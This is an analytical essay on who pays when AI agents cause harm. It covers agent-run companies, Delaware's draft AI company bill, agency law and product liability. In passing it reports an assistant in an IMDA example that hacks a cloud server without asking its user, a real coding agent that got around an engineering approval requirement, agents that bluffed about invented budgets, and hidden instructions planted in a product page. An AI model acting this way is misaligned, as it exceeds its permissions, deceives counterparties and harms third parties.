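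The form works better if a human or a company is the general partner and the agent is only a tool. Suppose an operator runs a trading agent as general partner, and 100 limited partners, who do not choose the trades, contribute $1,000 each. The partnership ends up owing $400,000, with only its original $100,000 to pay it. The limited partners lose $1,000 each, and the operator must pay the other $300,000. If the operator has that much, every creditor recovers in full, including strangers who never agreed to a cap. The operator also has a strong reason to test the agent and to stop it in time.

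None of this requires a new law. But under the looser American statutes, the operator could be a company with $1,000, or could choose a form of partnership that also caps the general partner's liability. To give creditors the old protection, a legislature would have to require a general partner with substantial assets.

### Does the old bargain still count?

Many American states have dropped the control rule, so a limited partner there can help run the business and keep the cap on his liability. Every state also gives a cap to a shareholder who runs his own company. Users' control over their AI agents is therefore not enough reason by itself to deny them a cap.

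The reforms mainly concerned suppliers and lenders, who had chosen to deal with the firm. Under the uniform acts, a pedestrian injured by the firm lost the right to collect from a managing investor as a side effect of changes that concerned misled creditors. That is a poor precedent for capping what strangers can recover from the user of an agent. The temptation to gamble is also as strong as it was in 1822, and probably stronger, because a user can set up an agent in minutes, while an investor then had to find a willing partner and advertise in two newspapers.

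### If the shop were a limited partner

The shop with the $10,000 account has no partner, so it has no limited partnership and owes the full $65,000. Suppose a statute let it register its agent as the general partner and itself as the limited partner, with the $10,000 as its contribution. Under the old control rule, the shop would still owe $65,000, because it told the agent what to order and could have stopped it. Under the 2001 act, it would lose only the $10,000, which the supplier and the stranger would share. Their claim against the agent for the other $55,000 would be worthless.

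If a purchasing company ran the agent as general partner and the shop stayed out of its decisions, the shop would lose $10,000 and the company would pay the remaining $55,000. The supplier and the stranger would recover everything, as long as the company had the money. If one shop in a hundred had a loss like this each year, the company would have to charge each shop at least $550 a year for taking the risk. The shop would also have to let the company decide what to buy, and most shopkeepers would probably rather choose their own stock.

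## The case for a separate company managed by the agent

An AI agent makes a poor general partner because it has no house or savings for creditors to take. A company needs no such partner, since it owes its own debts and pays them from its own assets. If an agent managed a company that its user owned, a claimant would know whom to sue, could collect from the company's assets in its bank account, and could use the company's records to find out what happened. The owner would ordinarily lose no more than what they had invested.

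### Electronic persons and ownerless companies

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to study making robots "electronic persons", along with other options such as compulsory insurance, compensation funds, and limited liability for owners and makers who paid into a fund. Limited liability for owners was a separate option from personality, so legislators could have adopted either one alone. Personality would have let a victim sue the robot, but the robot could have paid only if someone had given it money. In October 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

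According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho passed the first law denying personhood to AI in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024. These laws probably do not stop an AI from managing a company, because the company is the legal person and the AI only makes the company's decisions.

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that existing American law already allows a program to control a company. The founder of a limited liability company (LLC) signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever the program decides. The founder then resigns, leaving the program in control of a company that nobody owns. Many LLC statutes dissolve a company that goes too long without an owner. Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override that rule, but other scholars doubt that courts would agree. The argument is much safer if the founder stays on as owner and merely follows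 the program's decisions, because LLC statutes let owners choose almost any method of management. An ordinary Delaware corporation could not do the same because its directors must be human.

### Finding out which AI did it

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company to help identify which AI agent acted and who ran it, which has to be known before anyone can decide who pays. In their example, set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another developer's model and sends cheap open-source agents to test nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the user's home network has been connecting through a defense contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

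Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which groups AI systems by the goals they share so that a penalty affects the systems that caused the harm. They use the example of twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for Betty's actions and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behavior. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. Nobody knows in advance which of these cases applies to copies of an AI.

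The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Identifiable humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. A public register would list its owners.

An AI's act would count as the A-corp's only if it had a digital certificate. The AI manager would hold a secret cryptographic key and could issue more limited credentials to other agents. One agent might be allowed to spend up to $100, and another only to read network settings. A supplier's computer would check the credential against the register in a fraction of a second. If an agent with a $10,000 limit tried to order $25,000 of goods, the check would fail before the supplier shipped anything. In return, an A-corp could not disown a properly certified order by claiming that a subordinate agent had ignored its instructions.

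This would settle many arguments about authority and identify a responsible human much faster than an investigation could. But a register of agents and their users could do both without creating any companies. Unlike a register, a company can have property of its own, which thick identity depends on.

### Whether an agent would protect its company's money

An AI agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. Arbel and colleagues infer that if a court can take an A-corp's assets, its AI managers will try to keep it out of legal trouble. The managers will share their keys only with agents whose goals they trust, since a disloyal agent could spend everything. Managers who choose badly will run out of money, so the A-corps that survive will each behave like a single sensible agent. Nobody would have to look inside the software or decide whether it is conscious.

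If this works, it answers one of the main objections to a digital peculium, that software has nothing like a slave's hope of buying his freedom. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a human owner might pay good AI managers by letting them spend some of the A-corp's money on their own goals.

An online simulation, offered as evidence that AI systems respond to incentives, lets readers change the legal penalties and watch language models change their choices. The simulation makes it plausible that models take account of penalties described to them. It is weaker evidence about an agent in the middle of a job, which would have to notice the legal risk for itself.

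The theory also depends on how much money the company has. Suppose an A-corp holds $10,000, and its manager can save $3,000 by skipping a safety check. Skipping it creates a 10% chance of $200,000 in damage, or $20,000 on average. But the A-corp can lose only the $13,000 it would then have, so its expected loss is $1,300. A manager that maximizes the company's money will skip the check. If the A-corp held $200,000, the same manager would do the check.

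Future profits would make the manager more careful, because a bankrupt A-corp cannot earn them. In this example, they would have to be worth more than $17,000 to change the decision. An agent with only one task has no future profits to protect, and it may not care what happens to the company after the task ends.

Human owners could make matters worse by taking all of an A-corp's assets as dividends, a possibility Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote. If an owner did this every night, the agent would have no assets to protect and victims could not collect from the company. Weeding out badly run companies does not help those victims either, because when an A-corp fails over a judgment it cannot pay, the victim is left unpaid.

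Arbel and colleagues would nevertheless give owners limited liability by default. They argue that making an owner pay for harm he could not have prevented does not deter anyone, and that limiting liability would encourage people to use A-corps. Courts could still hold an owner personally liable if he put in too little money, mixed the company's funds with his own, committed fraud, or negligently created a harmful system. They are open to unlimited liability if experience shows that owners should bear more liability.

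The argument about deterrence seems hasty. An owner who cannot control an agent can still choose a safer one, buy insurance or decide not to use an agent at all. Full liability gives him a reason to consider all three, and it also compensates the victim.

They recognize that the market cannot protect strangers, because a pedestrian does not choose which AI-driven vehicle hits her. They would eventually require AI agents to register as A-corps before taking economically significant actions, and require businesses to check their credentials. The pedestrian would then know whom to sue, but the A-corp might have no money to pay her.

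Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, wanted to ban companies run by algorithms, which he thought would be useful mainly for crime. He also feared that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that a large country could refuse unregistered agents access to its markets and computing power. Governments may soon compete for these companies. Brakel (2026) reports in *Should AIs be people too?* that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026.

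### Delaware's draft

The most detailed legislative text is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft bill dated June 2. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and allow it to operate only in a supervised trial (a regulatory sandbox).

The draft has no sponsor or bill number, and by mid-November it had not reached the legislature. Its heading refers to the 153rd General Assembly, whose last regular session ended on June 30, so a legislator would have to introduce it in the next General Assembly, which first meets in January 2027. It would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house, because it imposes a tax and fees.

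Norm Ai, which sells compliance software, helped to design the plan. Its founder, John Nay, made the public case for the AIC with Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and they write that Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework for industry. The firm has a commercial interest in the result, since companies run by AI would be natural customers for its products. The Secretary of State would chair the committee that admits companies, and would also run the trial day to day and set the minimum capital. This is a good reason to read the liability provisions and not only the summary, though it doesn't make the plan a bad one.

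An AIC has exactly one owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. The draft's company rules allow a person to be the member, but the trial admits only businesses organized under Delaware law as members. The AIC's counterparties must also be businesses or other organizations. An AIC could buy paper from a corporation, but it could not sell to a consumer or deal with a plumber who trades in his own name. This keeps individuals from making risky contracts with an AIC, though an AIC could still harm them by accident.

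The draft makes the software a legal agent of the company, a status that the *Restatement* reserves for persons. It also sets a standard for judging the software's conduct, which maritime law could not do. A court would presume that the agent knew anything it could derive from its training and intended any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. An owner therefore could not easily defend an AIC by arguing that software has no intentions.

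The manager must keep a signed record of every action. If the AIC loses its manager, the member must appoint another AI agent within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

### The test of adequate capital

Much of the owner's protection depends on whether the AIC is "adequately capitalized". To qualify, an AIC must meet five conditions, two of which use a minimum amount of capital that the Secretary of State would set. Suppose the minimum is $5,000, and an AIC that resells office furniture has $12,000 in cash and $20,000 of inventory, and owes its suppliers $25,000.

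| Condition | Does the furniture company meet it? |
|---|---|
| It can continue in business | Probably |
| It has enough capital for the kind of business it does | Arguable |
| It can pay its debts as they fall due | Yes, if it sells enough stock in time |
| Its assets exceed its liabilities, including contingent ones, plus the minimum | Yes: $32,000 against $30,000 |
| Its cash and short-term securities at least equal the minimum | Yes: $12,000 against $5,000 |

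A new liability of $2,000 would make the company fail the fourth condition. That condition also covers contingent liabilities, such as a lawsuit the company may lose, but the draft does not explain how to value them. If a customer sues for $40,000 and has a one-in-four chance of winning, an accountant might record the liability as $40,000, $10,000 or nothing.

Only the second condition depends directly on how dangerous the business is. The same $12,000 might be plenty for reselling desks but far too little for flying delivery drones. This condition protects strangers the most, but it is the hardest to apply before an accident, and owners would naturally interpret it in their own favor.

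### When the owner has to pay

Under the draft's basic rule, as is usual for companies, the AIC is responsible for its own debts, and the member does not owe them merely for being the member.

When a company is run by software, a victim might be more tempted to argue that the owner should pay, either because the agent was just the owner's tool or because the whole company was acting as the owner's agent. The draft also blocks both arguments if the AIC was adequately capitalized when it acted. If it was not, the victim may try them but still has to persuade the court. For an owner, this may be the main advantage over an ordinary LLC, which offers no such statutory protection but also has no such capital requirement.

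Even if the company has enough capital, a member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. "Willful" here also covers violations that the wrongdoer should have known were of a prohibited kind. A member is also liable if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's statement of purpose. A Roman master could benefit from not looking too closely at his slave's trade, but a member who ignored signs that its furniture agent had begun trading currencies could owe the losses.

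The shield may not work in the cases it is mainly meant for. Another part of the draft requires the member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and lets a creditor enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC has $10,000, the minimum is $5,000, and the agent causes $100,000 of damage. To meet the fourth condition again, the AIC would need more than $105,000, so the member would have to add more than $95,000. The victim could then collect the full $100,000 from the company. On this reading, the member does not owe the victim anything, but has to give the company enough money to pay.

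A court might well reject that reading, because it would leave the basic rule with very little effect. The draft also lets a member dissolve the AIC at any time, and caps creditors' later claims against the member at whatever the member received after the dissolution. But "as necessary" sets no upper limit, and the duty seems to arise as soon as the company falls short, before the member has had time to dissolve it.

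Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez do not resolve whether the member's liability is limited or full. They describe the member as responsible for keeping the AIC adequately capitalized and as shielded unless it fails to do so. An owner could not tell from the June draft whether it was risking $10,000 or everything it had. One sentence stating the most a member can be required to contribute would fix this.

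Even a member with an unlimited duty can pay only what it has, and it may itself be an LLC with few assets. Applicants must prove that they too are adequately capitalized, but the draft defines "adequately capitalized" only for AICs. An owner might also spread risky work among many companies. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports two researchers' warning about a similar tactic, in which such companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves.

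### What a supplier would know

Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must give its owner's name and contact details, its registration number and the date the test will end. It must also explain that the law shields the company and its owner and that Delaware does not endorse the test, and it must say where to complain. A counterparty that goes ahead with a deal accepts Delaware's Court of Chancery as the only court for disputes over it.

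The list does not include how much money the AIC has. Katz's register of agents would have shown a supplier the size of the fund and the claims already open against it. Here the public certificate of formation may contain only names, addresses, the company's purpose and the fact that an AI is in charge. The financial evidence submitted for the trial stays confidential, so a supplier would learn that its claim has a limit but not the amount. The committee could order AICs to disclose more, and their capital would be the obvious addition.

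Suppliers also have to read the certificate, because the draft treats outsiders as knowing what is in it. If the furniture company ordered a boat, the seller could not claim that it didn't know the company's purpose. The draft does not settle whether such a contract binds the AIC.

The AIC protects its assets from the owner's personal creditors much better than a peculium does. If the owner stops paying rent, the landlord can claim the profits that the AIC would have distributed to the owner, or ask a court to sell the owner's interest in the company, but it cannot simply take the AIC's bank account. If the owner goes bankrupt, the owner stops being the AIC's member, and the AIC has to wind up unless it gets a new one. If it does wind up, it pays its own creditors before anything goes to the owner.

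An owner can still compete with those creditors by lending the company money. The draft counts a member's loan among the debts to pay in a winding up and does not rank it last. If an AIC owes $20,000 to its owner and $20,000 to a supplier and has $10,000 left, each might get $5,000. The Roman *actio tributoria* treated the master the same way. A court could rank the owner's loan last in some circumstances, but a supplier would have to ask for that.

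The trial is temporary. Each owner must complete its test within 24 months of registration, though officials can end it sooner. The program closes 30 months after it starts, and the whole Act expires 36 months after enactment. If the program took the maximum six months to start, it would end when the Act expired, so an AIC that registered 20 months after enactment would have at most 16 months. Yet some creditors of a dissolved AIC can sue for up to three years after it publishes a notice, by which time the Act may have expired. Delaware's general law may well preserve their claims, but the bill should state that those claims survive.

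### Rights for machines

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, object to the whole idea. They argue that a company run entirely by an AI would in practice give that AI a corporation's rights, and they think almost any rights for AI start a slippery slope that ends with humans losing power. They want natural persons to control AI systems, and they want the systems registered and their decisions readable in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability.

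The Delaware draft leaves the owner, called the member, more power than "run entirely" suggests. The member, which cannot be another AIC, can change the agent's training or close the company at any time. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, but the June draft lets only the member sue to enforce the company's rights.

It still falls short of what Hoel and Aguirre ask for. The member has to be another business, and the individual it names as its representative does not have to control the agent or be liable for harm the agent causes. The signed record must show what the agent did, but the agent does not have to explain why, so a list of 10,000 purchases would satisfy the rule without helping a judge much.

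Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, give some reason to expect firms to shift blame onto their software. They recall that when xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in 2025, the company blamed a code update that was independent of the model, and the apology appeared under Grok's name. No separate company stood between xAI and the public, but one would have made it easier for xAI to present the matter as someone else's responsibility.

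Supporters of AI-run companies reply that refusing to recognize them would not stop AI from doing business. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous networks beyond the reach of any court. Arbel and colleagues add that someone will receive the profits from automation regardless, and that a government can tax an A-corp it knows about. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical industries. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein had already argued that basic private-law rights are a prerequisite for further regulation of highly capable AI.

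Alexander and Simon (2026) go further in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, arguing that even if courts recognized some future AI systems as natural persons, American law would still allow a mandatory off-switch that suspended a dangerous system and kept a copy of it. If that is right, closing a mere company should raise no legal difficulty.

These replies show that governments could keep the legal power to tax, restrict or shut down AI-run companies. But part of Hoel and Aguirre's fear is that people could no longer use that power once such companies controlled much of the economy. The Delaware trial would involve too few companies, for too short a time, to settle this. The fear is a better argument against a permanent right to form such companies than against a trial that expires unless legislators renew it. The more urgent problem for the trial is the uncertainty about who pays.

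### If the shop used a company

Suppose the shop puts its $10,000 into a company that its agent manages. The agent orders $25,000 of goods on the company's credit and does $40,000 of damage to the stranger's website. A fire then destroys the goods before anyone can sell them.

If the company is an ordinary LLC and the court treats it as separate from the shop, the shop loses only its $10,000, which the supplier and the stranger share. The stranger might still recover more by suing the shop for its own negligence, for example if the shop had seen the agent overload other websites and let it continue.

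If the shop and the supplier both qualified for the Delaware trial, the result would depend on the member's duty to add capital. If the minimum were $5,000 and the liability shield held, the shop would again lose $10,000. If a court enforced the duty literally, the shop would have to add just over $60,000. The supplier and the stranger would then recover everything, and the shop would bear $65,000, as it would with no company.

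Without the fire, the shop would probably want the goods for its own shelves. It could not take them for free, because the draft bars a company from handing property to its owner if that would leave the company short of capital. Suppose the shop pays the company $25,000 for them. The company then has $35,000 to meet $65,000 of claims. If the shield works and the creditors share in proportion to their claims, the supplier gets about $13,460 and the stranger about $21,540. But if the company pays the supplier's bill before the stranger sues, the supplier is paid in full and only $10,000 remains for the stranger.

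## The case for full liability of users and developers

A digital peculium, a limited partnership and a company run by an AI agent can all leave creditors with less than they are owed. Many lawyers see no need for this and would apply the ordinary law of contract and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) to people who use or build AI agents, with no special limit on what they owe.

Advocates of full liability argue that a business should not get a new cap on its liability just because it has given an employee's job to software. Liability would still not be automatic, so a user who took reasonable care may owe an injured stranger nothing. A shopkeeper who trades through an ordinary company would still risk only what she put into it.

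### Why the software is not a legal agent

Deborah DeMott, the reporter who drafted the *Restatement*, defends this view in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). Mik's review, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), quotes the article's description of agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". The software is not the legal agent of either, because a legal agent owes its principal loyalty and may have to pay for losses it causes. Software cannot owe loyalty or pay for losses, however independently it operates. On DeMott's view, when a shop's software orders goods, the shop has ordered them.

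DeMott also warns against borrowing pieces of agency law without the rest. For example, the law usually treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows. Suppose a shop's software agent reads 40,000 product reviews, one of which reports that a heater caught fire. If the rule covered software, a court might treat the shop as having known about the fire when it sold the heater. DeMott thinks this could simplify litigation. Mik is more doubtful, because the rule assumes knowledge in a human brain, and it is hard to find out what a neural network "knows".

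DeMott and Mik also disagree about apparent authority. DeMott would use it to hold people liable when they present software as able to act for them. Mik replies that someone who talks to Amazon's shopping bot probably sees only Amazon, not a principal and an agent, and that Amazon is liable anyway if the bot is its tool. Mik seems right about bots on a company's own website. DeMott's approach is more useful when a supplier gets an order from an outside assistant that names the customer it is buying for, because the supplier then sees two parties.

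Kolt uses agency law to diagnose problems with AI agents, without applying it directly to software. These problems arise when agents know more than their principals, fill gaps in their instructions, serve someone else's interests or pass work to other agents. The usual remedies work badly for AI agents, because a bonus may not change how they behave and a person cannot watch thousands of decisions a minute.

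Agency law could even make things worse if applied carelessly. Whether an employer answers for a worker's wrongs depends partly on how much control the employer has. Kolt quotes another scholar's warning that operators of AI could avoid liability by failing to control it. If one shop checks every order over $1,000 and another checks nothing, the second shop should not have the better defense. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to pay for it.

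In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) rely much more heavily on agency rules. They call AI systems "non-personal agents" and attribute what the systems do to the people and firms behind them. They argue that the more discretion a firm gives its software, the more of the risk it should bear. In their experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software license 100 times. The agents always reached agreement, but they invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that nobody had given them. An employer is generally liable for a negotiator who lies in the course of the job, and Gervais and Nay see no reason to treat software differently. The experiment covers only one simulated setting, but it makes it harder for a firm to say that it could not have expected its agent to bluff.

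Gervais and Nay reject personhood for AI because it would place responsibility on something that a court cannot usefully fine or punish. Nay also promotes Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company. The two positions are consistent because the company, not the software, would be the legal person. But the company is meant to limit its owner's losses, and attributing the software's acts to someone never does that by itself.

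For most contracts, it makes no difference whether the law treats software as a tool or as an agent. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) argues that bots are tools because they cannot consent, and adds that whoever deploys them would be bound even if the bots were agents. The two theories give different results when the software exceeds its instructions.

### Whose contract it is

American statutes had settled part of this question by 2000. The federal E-SIGN Act of that year (U.S. Code, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*) prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, points out that the Act doesn't explain what makes an action attributable.

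State law goes a little further. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Its rule on automated transactions, as enacted in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions. A shop therefore cannot get out of an order just because nobody there saw it. The act also attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and under the drafters' comments, that includes acts of the person's electronic agent.

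The best-known case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could fly first and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on its website contradicted this, and the airline refused to give him the discount. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

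*Moffatt* is weaker authority than its fame suggests because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal also found the airline liable for a careless statement, not for breaking a contract that the chatbot had made. But the airline's defense shows why lawyers worry about calling software an agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) predicts that companies will try harder to limit their liability for software as people attribute more independence to it.

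The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, which has no force until a country enacts it. The model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on a different procedure for attribution. Under an optional provision, a counterparty cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the counterparty knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. For example, if an agent offered a $2,500 laptop for $25, the buyer probably could not hold the seller to that price.

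Singapore's courts approached a similar problem differently in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), which IMDA discusses. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had lost access to outside prices through its own mistake. B2C2's trading program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The majority enforced the trades. For a program that follows fixed rules, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing it, and B2C2's programmer had not known of any mistake. The dissenting judge asked whether a reasonable trader who saw the price would have recognized a serious error. His test is easier to apply to an AI agent, whose programmer may never have considered the price, but it makes the enforceability of trades harder to predict.

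### When a private limit fails

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a user who wants to escape a contract made by an agent will usually argue either that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. The electronic transactions statutes make the first argument difficult when the user deliberately set up the software to buy things. The second depends on what the counterparty knew, and sometimes on whether the court treats the software as an agent or a tool.

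Suppose the shop privately tells its agent to spend no more than $10,000, and the agent orders $25,000 of goods.

| What the supplier saw | If a court applies agency rules | If the software is the shop's tool |
|---|---|---|
| The shop had presented the software as its buyer, and the supplier did not know the limit | The order binds the shop | The order binds the shop |
| The shop had told nobody about the software, and the supplier did not know the limit | The order may not bind the shop | The order probably binds the shop |
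| The supplier knew the limit | The order does not bind the shop | The order probably does not bind the shop |

The theories differ in the middle row. Under agency law, the shop may have done nothing that would create apparent authority. If the software is a tool, the order itself is the shop's conduct, and contract law asks what a reasonable supplier would have understood from it. Gervais and Nay cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which the court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had been joking. The supplier cannot see the agent's private instructions, just as Lucy could not know what Zehmer privately intended.

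The tool theory is better for ordinary orders because the shop chose the software and wrote the limit. It needs an exception for a supplier that tricked the agent, for example by placing hidden instructions in a product page to make it order more. That supplier caused the mistake and should not profit from it.

A user who wants a limit to bind a supplier therefore has to make it known to the supplier before the deal. If payment systems begin to send the limit with each order, more suppliers will know it and fall into the bottom row. Even then, a shop that keeps goods it did not validly order will normally have to pay what they are worth.

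### The assistant that broke into a server

Strangers present a harder problem, because there is no contract to interpret. In an example from IMDA's discussion paper, a company called Y sells Alice a general-purpose assistant. She keeps her contact and card details in a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z, and tells the assistant to ask her before it does anything sensitive. One night it has to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight, but Z is down for maintenance. The assistant hacks into Z's servers to get the document. This prolongs the outage and exposes the files of other customers, some of whom become victims of identity theft. The assistant's log shows that it would normally have asked Alice, but didn't because it reasoned that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

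Suppose Z loses $300,000 and the other customers lose $100,000. The working group did not decide who should pay under negligence or strict liability, but its analysis makes some answers much more likely than others.

Under negligence, Alice would probably pay nothing. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user". She had told the assistant to ask first, and supervising it constantly would defeat the purpose of having one. The company that supplied the browser controls would probably not pay either, because its tool worked as intended.

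Y is the most likely defendant. It would have to pay if it had not properly tested whether the assistant followed instructions or had not included a way to require approval. The developer of the underlying model might have to pay part of the damages if its safeguards against illegal acts were poor. Y's terms of use make users responsible for whatever the assistant does, but Z and its customers never agreed to those terms.

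Z would still have to prove that Y owed it a duty of care and that the harm was foreseeable. Singapore courts might hold that Y's relationship with Z was too distant to create a duty, since Y would otherwise owe one to everyone on the internet. Y could also argue that nobody would expect a booking assistant to hack a server. The law usually requires only that the type of harm be foreseeable, not how it happens, but members of the group disagreed about whether that was enough here. One member described a real coding agent that needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone, and found a way around the requirement. Y's argument is getting weaker because companies now know from such incidents that an agent might get around an obstacle when no one is available to help.

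If everyone took reasonable care, nobody pays under negligence. Z would bear its $300,000 and its customers their $100,000.

Strict liability would change that result. The group considered making the model developer, the system provider and any business that deployed the agent liable without proof of fault. Claimants could sue any of them, or the law could name one company to pay first. Y, the obvious choice, would pay $400,000 and then seek a contribution from the model developer. If a court put the developer's share at 40%, Y would get $160,000 back. Alice, as a consumer, would again pay nothing to the victims.

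Strict liability gives companies a reason to be careful, because careful companies should have fewer accidents to pay for. If $50,000 of testing reduces Y's expected claims from $400,000 to $100,000, Y can expect to save $250,000 overall by testing. Some members objected that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. The objection has more force for users, who may take less care if someone else always pays.

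The group also worried about unlimited claims, and raised the idea of restricting strict liability to a fixed sum or to victims one or two steps away from the agent. If liability stopped at one step, Y would owe Z but perhaps not the customers whose files leaked. A regime designed to compensate victims could thus reintroduce a special cap.

### Herbosch's changes to tort law

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that tort law needs adjustments rather than a new framework. He uses economic analysis to ask which rule would give developers, deployers and victims good reasons to avoid harm. He proposes strict liability for developers, with exceptions where a deployer made a free and informed choice to take the risk, or where much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. A doctor who uses a scan-reading tool after a thorough warning about its errors has made such a choice and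 should bear more of the liability, whereas a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car made no choice about its software.

American product law imposes strict liability for a manufacturing defect, such as a bottle that leaves the factory cracked, but liability for a design defect usually depends on whether a reasonable alternative design existed. An AI system that makes an occasional mistake normally falls under the design rule, so its developer is not automatically liable. Herbosch suggests counting inadequate training as a manufacturing defect instead.

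The suggestion would help victims, but courts would still have to decide what "inadequate" means. If they treated every serious error as proof of inadequate training, developers would be liable for nearly everything. Requiring victims to compare the training with what a reasonable developer would have done would make the case much like a negligence case again. Herbosch's other proposal seems easier to apply. Courts would test the alternatives strictly and count not using AI as one of them where people could do the job.

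He would keep negligence for deployers, but hold those who know more to a higher standard. Victims would still bear some losses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shop's agent will do $40,000 of damage to a stranger's website, and that preventing it would cost $5,000. The expected damage is $4,000, so under the usual economic test the shop is not negligent if it does nothing, and the stranger bears all of any damage that happens. Under strict liability the shop would also do nothing, but it would pay the stranger $40,000 if the damage happened.

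Victims may also be unable to prove which component failed. Herbosch would draw on medical malpractice cases, where some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. Suppose poor monitoring reduced a website owner's chance of avoiding a $40,000 loss from 60% to 20%. A court could award 40% of the loss, or $16,000, instead of the full amount or nothing. Herbosch also thinks requiring developers and deployers to keep logs would help courts establish what happened.

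Holding only users liable would miss some of the people who shape an agent's behavior. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that uses hidden settings to make a shopping agent favor stores that share revenue with it. *Acting with AI* (2026) would distinguish cases where a person uses the software as a tool, plans with it, or sees it deviate on its own. It would apply product law to the tool cases and the test for independent contractors to cases of joint planning. Because that test depends on control, it would need a safeguard against the problem Kolt identifies, or users would have a reason to control their agents less.

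### Product liability in the European Union

European law is about to become stricter for developers. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and, as IMDA notes, covers AI systems placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

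The directive also bars contracts and national laws from limiting what a developer owes an injured person, so a European country could not apply a digital peculium to claims under the directive. The 1985 directive, by contrast, let countries cap a producer's total liability for identical defective products at €70 million or more.

But the directive covers only some losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. Someone whose assistant deletes the family photographs may have a claim. If Alice's assistant had broken into a European server, Z could not use the directive because it is a company, and the identity-theft victims would probably fail because their losses were purely financial. The directive also does not make users liable merely for using an agent, and it exempts free and open-source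 software supplied outside a commercial activity.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. This would have helped claimants suing users or developers for negligence. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still governs most claims by businesses and most claims against users.

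### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have tried to keep people responsible for AI systems by declaring that the systems cannot be legal persons. In June 2026, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, in The Regulatory Review, counted at least nine states that had enacted or introduced such measures. Idaho passed one, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and then Utah. Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and the article listed others as pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

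Both chambers of Tennessee's legislature passed the state's bill in April, by votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The bill was still awaiting the governor's signature on April 26.

Ohio's H.B. 469 is the broadest of the bills described here. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and bar every form of legal personhood for them (Meeker, 2025, *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*). It would also stop an AI from having legal rights as a spouse, manager or property owner, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) describes the bill's aim as outlawing "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defense. The bill will lapse at the end of December 2026 unless the legislature passes it first.

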